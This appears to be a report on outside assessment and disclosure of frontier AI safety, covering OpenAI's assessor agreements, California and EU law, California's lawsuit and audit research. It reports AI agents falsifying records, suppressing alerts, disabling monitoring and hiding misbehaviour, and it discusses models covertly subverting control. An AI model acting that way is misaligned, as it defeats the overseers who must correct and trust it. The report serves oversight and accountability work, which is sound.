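On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors will get access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while OpenAI is training models and using them internally.

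Apollo's terms are close enough to METR's terms at Anthropic for a direct comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
| Material | Internal systems, on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | For the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
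| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information as with colleagues | Researchers who can provide context |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions |
| Comment on redactions | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the grounds for redaction explicitly include the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, so Apollo, like METR in November, could be free to state its conclusions but unable to show the evidence for them.

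Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them to try.
3. They have not tried during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean record from tests and internal use is much less reassuring. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining subjects, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. If the work lasts four months from the signing of the agreements, it will end in mid-March 2027.

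#### What employees say

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if the monitoring records confirmed it, or if OpenAI agreed to attest to it. Otherwise, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant.

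The rule has some advantages. Employees can be mistaken, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for its accuracy. Apollo's right to report a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI to answer.

But staff conversations are most useful for learning things that nobody wrote down, which are also the hardest to establish independently. To request an attestation, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI what it had learned, and OpenAI might be able to guess which employee had told Apollo. The rule therefore weakens the protection METR sought when it proposed private interviews, even if no manager attends.

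#### METR and Goodfire

In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR will be able to sample checkpoints from the run and examine records of the model's attempts, along with the warnings that OpenAI's monitors produced. Within those limits, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments.

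This partly fills a gap in the Hugging Face investigation, which did not cover how the agents' behaviour developed during training. It still covers only one selected run, so it could miss a problem in another. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitoring systems, after an earlier, similar exercise.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training by analysing the internal activity of its models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. The description supports his view, since the work may make the models safer but is not mainly meant to tell the public how safe they are.

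#### The September pledge

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fall short of Altman's promise. He understood Altman to have promised employee-level access, as Anthropic had. OpenAI did not mention that promise when it presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

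Anthropic let METR see roughly what its own risk staff can see, except for certain subjects, while OpenAI generally gives assessors what they need to investigate a particular question. An assessor focused on one question may reach a firm answer sooner, but is less likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

Anthropic has so far given this level of access to only one organisation. OpenAI called its agreements a first phase and could widen them later.

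### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Assessors' access to staff also depends on whether employees feel safe talking to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

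Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reproduces. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

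Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reason for the dismissals a pretext. Wang wrote that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups would now fear being dismissed next.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said its investigation had confirmed that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it referred to a "significant breach of trust". Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

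The two accounts agree that contact with outside safety organisations was part of OpenAI's case. They disagree about whether the researchers shared anything they weren't allowed to share, and about whether OpenAI would have dismissed them anyway. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without disclosing the same sensitive information. Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they hadn't seen the evidence either.

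In an open letter of 8 October, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and others. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations. Balesni and Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The November agreements show that the relationship continued for at least the following six weeks.

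Whichever account is true, the dismissals could make assessments less informative. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say has good reason to tell an assessor as little as possible, and the assessor can't easily detect omissions. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving staff written rules on what they may discuss with each assessor, and by giving written reasons if it disciplines someone for breaking them.

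## Studies of laws, commitments and company responses

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their embedded assessors and negotiated what those assessors could see and publish. A law can remove some of these choices by requiring a company to publish a document, send one to a regulator or undergo an audit. California and the European Union have such laws for frontier models. Companies have also made legally unenforceable promises to governments. Researchers have begun to study whether companies keep these promises and whether they act when an outsider finds a problem.

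### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. A system card can serve as this report.

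The report only has to summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer in the invented hacking case could probably comply by stating that the model solved 12 of 40 hacking problems, that this was below its threshold, and that no outsider was involved. A second team would still have none of the materials it needs to rerun the test.

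A company can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A court could therefore compare the two versions later.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to outsiders, but sharing the model with an evaluator doesn't count. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach, so it would not have had to publish a report on it. The law addresses internal models mainly by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries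 are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach could qualify only under the remaining part. This covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified some records, but lawyers could disagree about whether that qualifies. The office will publish yearly incident reports from January 2027. Because the reports will be anonymised and aggregated, readers may not be able to connect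 an incident with any claim in a system card.

### What European regulators receive

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's code of practice. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both must still comply with the Act.

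The code asks for much more detail about tests than SB 53 does, but the detail goes to the European Commission's AI Office.

| Document | Who receives it | When | Information about safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (California) | The public | By release | Summaries of risk assessments and results |
| Summary of risk from internal use (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Usually every three months | Summary only |
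| Model documentation form (EU code) | AI Office on request, with some parts for companies that build on the model | Ready by release | Little, as it mainly covers design, training, data and energy use |
| Safety and security model report (EU code) | AI Office | Normally before release | Methods, tasks, scoring, elicitation, comparisons with people, and sample inputs and outputs |
| Summary of the framework and model report (EU code) | The public | If needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summary, without sensitive material |
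| Summary of training content (AI Act) | The public | By release | None |

The safety report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. With this information, the office's staff could judge the invented developer's test about as well as someone reading a model card that met most of the STREAM standard. For instance, they could see that the model had only one attempt at each task. The code also lists reproducibility as one feature of a rigorous evaluation.

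To rerun the test, the office would need the tasks, the checkpoint and the harness as well as the description. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. The Act is therefore the only law described here under which a government could plausibly obtain what it needs to rerun the test. Confidentiality rules would limit what the public learned from the rerun.

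New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to California's approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. None of these laws requires a developer to publish enough for an outsider to repeat a safety evaluation.

### Rules for auditors

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the delay was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires developers only to describe their approach to using outside assessors.

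In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability for harm, which gives companies some reason to pay for one.

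From January 2029, auditors will have to register with the state before offering a covered audit. They can't take on work if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect their objectivity. They also can't assess their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. Auditors must include results and supporting documentation in their reports, and keep these for at least ten years. They can also seek a voluntary state credential as an "independent verification organization".

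The laws cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that the invented developer followed its published procedure for hacking tests without asking whether one attempt per task was sensible. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating would probably fall outside the definition.

Nine days after signing the laws, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies. In Illinois, SB 315 makes annual audits mandatory from 2028.

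### Frameworks too vague to break

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, so the law's effect depends on what the company wrote in it. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

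They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. This would be 54 per cent, so the typical company could triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, meaning safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
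| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The criteria include whether outsiders review a company's test protocols and whether they replicate its evaluations. A company scores well by committing to these practices in writing. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match what companies do, and that they checked for the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company that invites outsiders to repeat its tests but never promised to could therefore score badly. Several companies have revised their frameworks since the study, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

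The wording problems matter more than the scores. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to find that a company has broken its commitment.

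SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. For any developer large enough to have to publish a framework, a single fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since a company that promises to have outsiders replicate every hacking test is easier to fine than one that promises to use outside experts "as appropriate".

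SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This rule could also be difficult to apply. In a case like Anthropic's August risk report, a court would have to decide whether a public statement was misleading even though it was accurate according to the company's private figures, and how closely the statement concerned catastrophic risk.

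### California's suit against OpenAI

No fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models seems to have been announced by mid-November 2026. The Commission gained the power to impose the AI Act fines only in August. The most prominent enforcement action so far relies on older, more general laws.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested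 models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight.

The state's claims about disclosure extend beyond the breach to OpenAI's promises about safety and security. It alleges that these were deceptive because the company was developing models that cheated, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other organisations' systems. In the complaint, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also argues that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

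OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, which included publishing technical and independent reports. It also said the state was singling it out for a challenge that every major AI company had identified.

Both descriptions could be partly true. OpenAI published a lot after the breach, and the METR and Redwood investigation gave outsiders an unusually detailed account of it. But those reports can't show whether OpenAI's earlier statements about its safeguards were accurate. To prove deception, the state would need to compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time. A lawsuit may be better suited to this than a voluntary assessment, because a court can order a company to produce records and its employees to testify.

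According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents in tests. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. Readers can't tell how serious the figure is, or compare it with other companies' figures, without a definition of losing control and the number of tests OpenAI ran.

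California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims. The claims don't depend mainly on SB 53, so even a victory for the state might not settle what counts as violating a safety framework.

The case could also discourage disclosure. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may notice that a candid report can be used as evidence against the company that published it. But if the court punishes OpenAI for misleading statements, other companies will also have a reason to be more candid.

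### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects including outside testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each against what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

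The 16 companies averaged 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 and Apple lowest with 13.3. All 16 had reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Eight got credit for having outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, and two, Anthropic and OpenAI, got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

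The commitment to label AI-generated images and audio slightly inflates the overall average. Companies scored 92 per cent on it, but half of them had no such products and earned their points automatically. Without the four indicators for this commitment, the average falls to about 47 per cent.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke its commitments. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did. The commitments also covered only new models more powerful than existing ones, so a company that released none may have had nothing to report. The wording was often vague, and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves, for instance, what it means to "empower" a safety team. The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6 per cent of decisions, compared with 89.4 per cent in the 2025 transparency index.

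The paper includes every score and the reasons for it, which makes its findings easier to check than most of the claims it covers. It gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent. The scores show that the difference comes entirely from Palantir, which receives zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

The study can't show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed next averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. To measure the effect, they would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and preferably to compare it with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such commitments report within six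 months what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

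The signatories of the White House AI accord agreed to four layers of control. The accord's wording, reproduced in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), doesn't require companies to publish anything about these layers and sets no deadline for putting them in place. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

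Nobody has defined what would count as keeping the accord, but the terms suggest some reasonable tests.

| What companies agreed to do | Evidence that a company had done it |
|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack other systems | A description of the monitoring, which models it covers, and a record of failures |
| Empower an internal team to check the controls and make sure that someone fixes any problems | The team's authority to stop work, and dates when it found and closed problems |
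| Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work | The assessor's name, terms, access and conclusions, with a list of what it could not examine |
| Have an independent board committee oversee the controls and receive reports from the assessors | The committee's members, and confirmation from the assessors that it received their full reports |

By these tests, OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors begin to fulfil the third promise. They show that the company has arranged assessments, but not yet that its controls work. A company could also meet the wording of the third promise by hiring a little-known firm for a week and publishing nothing. The first promise is the hardest to keep, because a single unauthorised intrusion would break it if readers take "ensure" literally.

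The new accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company should do what, but like them, it gives the public no way to check that companies comply. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to agree on a common report. The document also says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Under an executive order that Trump signed in June, the US government separately seeks a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is about as long as the 20 business days described in the EU's code as appropriate for most evaluations.

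### Do companies act on outside findings?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to find out how companies respond to third-party assessments. Stephen Casper, who had earlier argued that auditors need more than black-box access, wrote it with Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler.

The study covered 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. The team classed 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance.

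The team then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and it had to be proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and credit the outside finding. The team found no such response to 154 findings, or 86 per cent.

Companies may have acted on more than 14 per cent of the significant findings. A company that fixed a fault without announcing it, or announced the fix without naming the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies have plausible reasons for both. Describing a repaired jailbreak could help someone find the next one, and several teams may have reported the same fault. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings with no recorded response, they would have acted on 57 per cent of the significant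 findings. Public records can't show whether the true figure is closer to 57 or 14 per cent. Companies also had less time to respond to the newest reports, some of which came out only three months before the study.

The 25 documented responses may also be too favourable because a company can credit an outside report for a change it had already planned, and a published fix may not work. After AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Such a response could meet the study's definition even though nobody outside the company knows whether the model became safer.

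To show that a finding caused a change, a researcher would need to know what the company planned before it received the finding, when it made the change, and what reason its staff gave. An embedded assessor might find this in internal records. An outsider using public documents usually knows only the order of events, which is weak evidence because a company that updates its models every few weeks will often change something soon after a report appears.

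The 86 per cent figure is therefore a good measure of how rarely the public can trace a finding to a fix, but not of how often companies fix things. The lack of public information is still a serious problem, because a customer who reads that an evaluator found a dangerous fault usually can't learn from public records whether it is still there.

Governments didn't do much better. The Belfer Center team found documented evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case. The team compared this with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the repairs. Under such a procedure, OpenAI would have had to give AISI the launch version of GPT-5.5 and enough time to retry the jailbreak.

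## Theory and experiments on secrecy, selective disclosure and auditor independence

A company may have a good reason not to explain how it fixed a dangerous fault. Companies give similar reasons for keeping their safety tests private: published test questions end up in training data, details can help attackers, and some methods are trade secrets. Each reason justifies withholding some details, but companies also withhold many that none of these reasons covers.

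### What the arguments for secrecy cover

A test's tasks and answers could end up in a model's training data, which is a good reason to hide them. That reason doesn't apply to the time limit or the number of attempts, because a model can't improve its score by memorising those.

Assessors also have a reason to hide their tests from developers, who could train models on them. But an assessor who runs a private test through a developer's service sends every question to the developer's computers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to read, keep or train on such questions without permission. They also suggest that assessors add "canary" data to their tests to help detect later whether a model has trained on them.

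Disclosure could help attackers if it includes working exploits, methods of getting around safeguards, or much of the material on biology, where even an answer key may be hazardous. An exploit loses most of its value once people have installed the patch, but a way of making a pathogen more dangerous could stay useful for decades.

Trade secrecy covers the model's weights, training methods and perhaps an in-house evaluation harness, but hardly the scores of five professionals who took the same test as the model.

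Applied to the parts of a safety evaluation, the three arguments give roughly this result:

| Detail | Would publishing it spoil the test? | Could it help attackers? | Could it reveal a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Yes | Yes, in biology and hacking | Rarely |
| Checkpoint | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation methods | Rarely | Yes, if they get around safeguards | Sometimes |
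| Harness | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Grader's instructions | Sometimes, if a model could learn to please the grader | Rarely | Rarely |
| Number of runs and spread of results | No | No | No |
| Human baseline | No | No | No |
| Threshold, and when the company set it | No | Rarely | Rarely |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, recommends "a nuanced approach to evaluation transparency" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, because openness has to be balanced against keeping tests effective. This balance is a reasonable concern for the information in the top half of the table, but it is no reason to withhold the information in the last three rows.

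A strong reason not to publish something may not be a reason to withhold it from a few people. For example, showing test questions to a confidential reviewer doesn't add them to anyone's training data. But export controls may still stop foreign nationals from seeing certain material, and a developer may fear that an assessor who also works with its competitors will pass something on. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would give them a conflict of interest.

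### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies can be expected to disclose voluntarily. If sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign of poor quality, so nearly every seller will choose to disclose.

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have models with safety scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100. Customers know these four scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a model they expect to be safer. If no developer discloses its score, customers assume each model scores 50, the average.

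| Companies still silent | Score customers assume for each | Companies that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 50 | A (80) and B (60) |
| C and D | 30 | C (40) |
| D | 20 | None |

Once companies A and B have disclosed their scores, customers think less of the silent companies, so C discloses too. By then customers have worked out D's score, so staying silent no longer hides it.

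Frontier AI companies disclose much less than this theory predicts, as their low scores in the transparency index suggest. If the theory held, a company's silence about a safety test would be almost as informative as a bad result, but several of the theory's assumptions fail for safety tests.

#### Proof is expensive

Suppose each company loses the equivalent of 15 points by proving its score, through staff time, assessors' fees and revealed secrets. A and B still disclose. C would be left with 25 if it disclosed, less than the 30 that customers assume for a silent company. C and D therefore both stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart.

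If companies can't prove their scores at all, the argument fails completely, because D can claim to have scored 80. Safety claims are often closer to this case, as Chaudhury's audit suggests.

#### Outsiders don't know which results exist

Customers can hold silence against a company only if they know it has a result to disclose. Suppose there are now eight companies, two with each score, and only one of each pair has run the test. Disclosure is free again. The tested companies with 80 and 60 disclose, and the other six say nothing. Those six average just over 43, so the tested company with 40 does better by staying silent. Customers can't tell whether it is hiding a result or never ran the test.

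Outsiders rarely have a list of the tests a developer has run and may not even know that a model exists. For example, few people outside OpenAI could have asked about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before the company disclosed it.

#### Companies choose the measure

A company that runs several versions of a test can publish the best result without lying. If it scores 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 on five versions, its average is 20, but it can truthfully report 50. Readers who knew about the other four results would discount that score. The choice of which result to publish can matter a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

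Customers also have to care about the result. A business that uses a chatbot to answer emails won't suffer most of the harm if someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital, so it may not pay extra for a model that is harder to misuse.

#### When silence is still informative

Readers can infer the most from a company's silence when the company must have the information and could publish it easily and safely. If a developer reports a score but not the number of attempts, readers can reasonably suspect that the number would weaken the claim, because the developer knows it and publishing it would not help attackers. The developer may just have been careless, however. Silence about the questions in a bioweapons test is much weaker evidence, because a responsible company would withhold them whatever the result.

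Assessors with internal access can draw firmer conclusions because they know more about which records exist. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should hold it against a company if it refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards allow. They also recommend preregistration, in which assessors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. If developers also publicly registered their own tests, readers would know which results were missing.

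### The Gujarat trial

An outside assessor can solve some of these problems, but only by reporting honestly. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether auditors' honesty depends on how they are chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

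Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, with readings of the pollutants in their air and water. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The fee averaged 24,000 rupees and was usually less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had probably invented their readings.

The trial covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system with four parts:

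- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks.

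The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of these factories, without using the results to judge or pay the auditors.

| Result near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
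| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

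About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. This estimate is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's penalties. Factories that exceeded a limit more than tenfold faced the harshest penalties, such as losing their electricity, in over 70 per cent of cases. For those less than 50 per cent over, the figure was under 10 per cent, so accurate reports gave them less reason to change their behaviour.

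Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They introduced most of the parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, a central pool without random assignment would still let factories shop for a lenient auditor.

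### What carries over to AI

AI companies also choose their assessors, and assessors who want to be chosen again have a reason to be lenient even if, like METR, they receive access instead of fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing in the first contributions. The fund would make assessors less dependent on any one company's money. But if companies could still choose their assessors and decide what to show them, the plan would lack the part of the Gujarat system that stopped factories from shopping around for auditors.

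Random assignment of auditors would be harder in AI. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms took part, all doing similar work that needed about three one-day visits per factory. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist AI assessors employ only a few hundred people in total, and many of these organisations concentrate on one subject, so a biology group would achieve little by testing for deception. A regulator could instead choose at random among the groups qualified for a particular job, provided it could also require the company to give the chosen group access. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client, as they certainly do in frontier AI.

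Rechecks may be the easiest part of the pollution audit scheme to copy for AI. A second assessor could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint. However, pollution auditors and the colleges that checked them used the same standard procedures, and the law set the pollution limits. Two honest AI assessors can get different scores if they use different test harnesses. An accuracy bonus would make little sense until assessors agreed on what counts as the right answer, and for a judgement such as METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, there may be nothing to check it against.

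Gujarat's rules also fixed which pollutants auditors had to measure. AI assessors, by contrast, often help decide what to test, and AISI argues that freedom from conflicts of interest matters for this choice as well as for the results. A biased assessor could avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the company and report every score accurately, so rechecking the scores wouldn't reveal the bias.

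The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to AI. It seems to have depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders, and the Belfer Center team found that governments rarely take binding action on findings about AI. More honest assessments might still help customers and companies, but the trial gives little reason to expect that honesty alone would make models safer.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI assessors slant their conclusions. The rate of false reporting among auditors in Gujarat can't be used as an estimate, because those auditors charged too little to cover the work and faced few checks.

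### Weaker evidence, weaker claims

Even an honest assessor may be unable to publish the evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that papers at the NeurIPS conference make weaker claims in such cases. Under their system, authors list each safety claim, what they tested, how uncertain the result is, and which of three disclosure tiers they want.

| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the authors may claim |
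|---|---|---|
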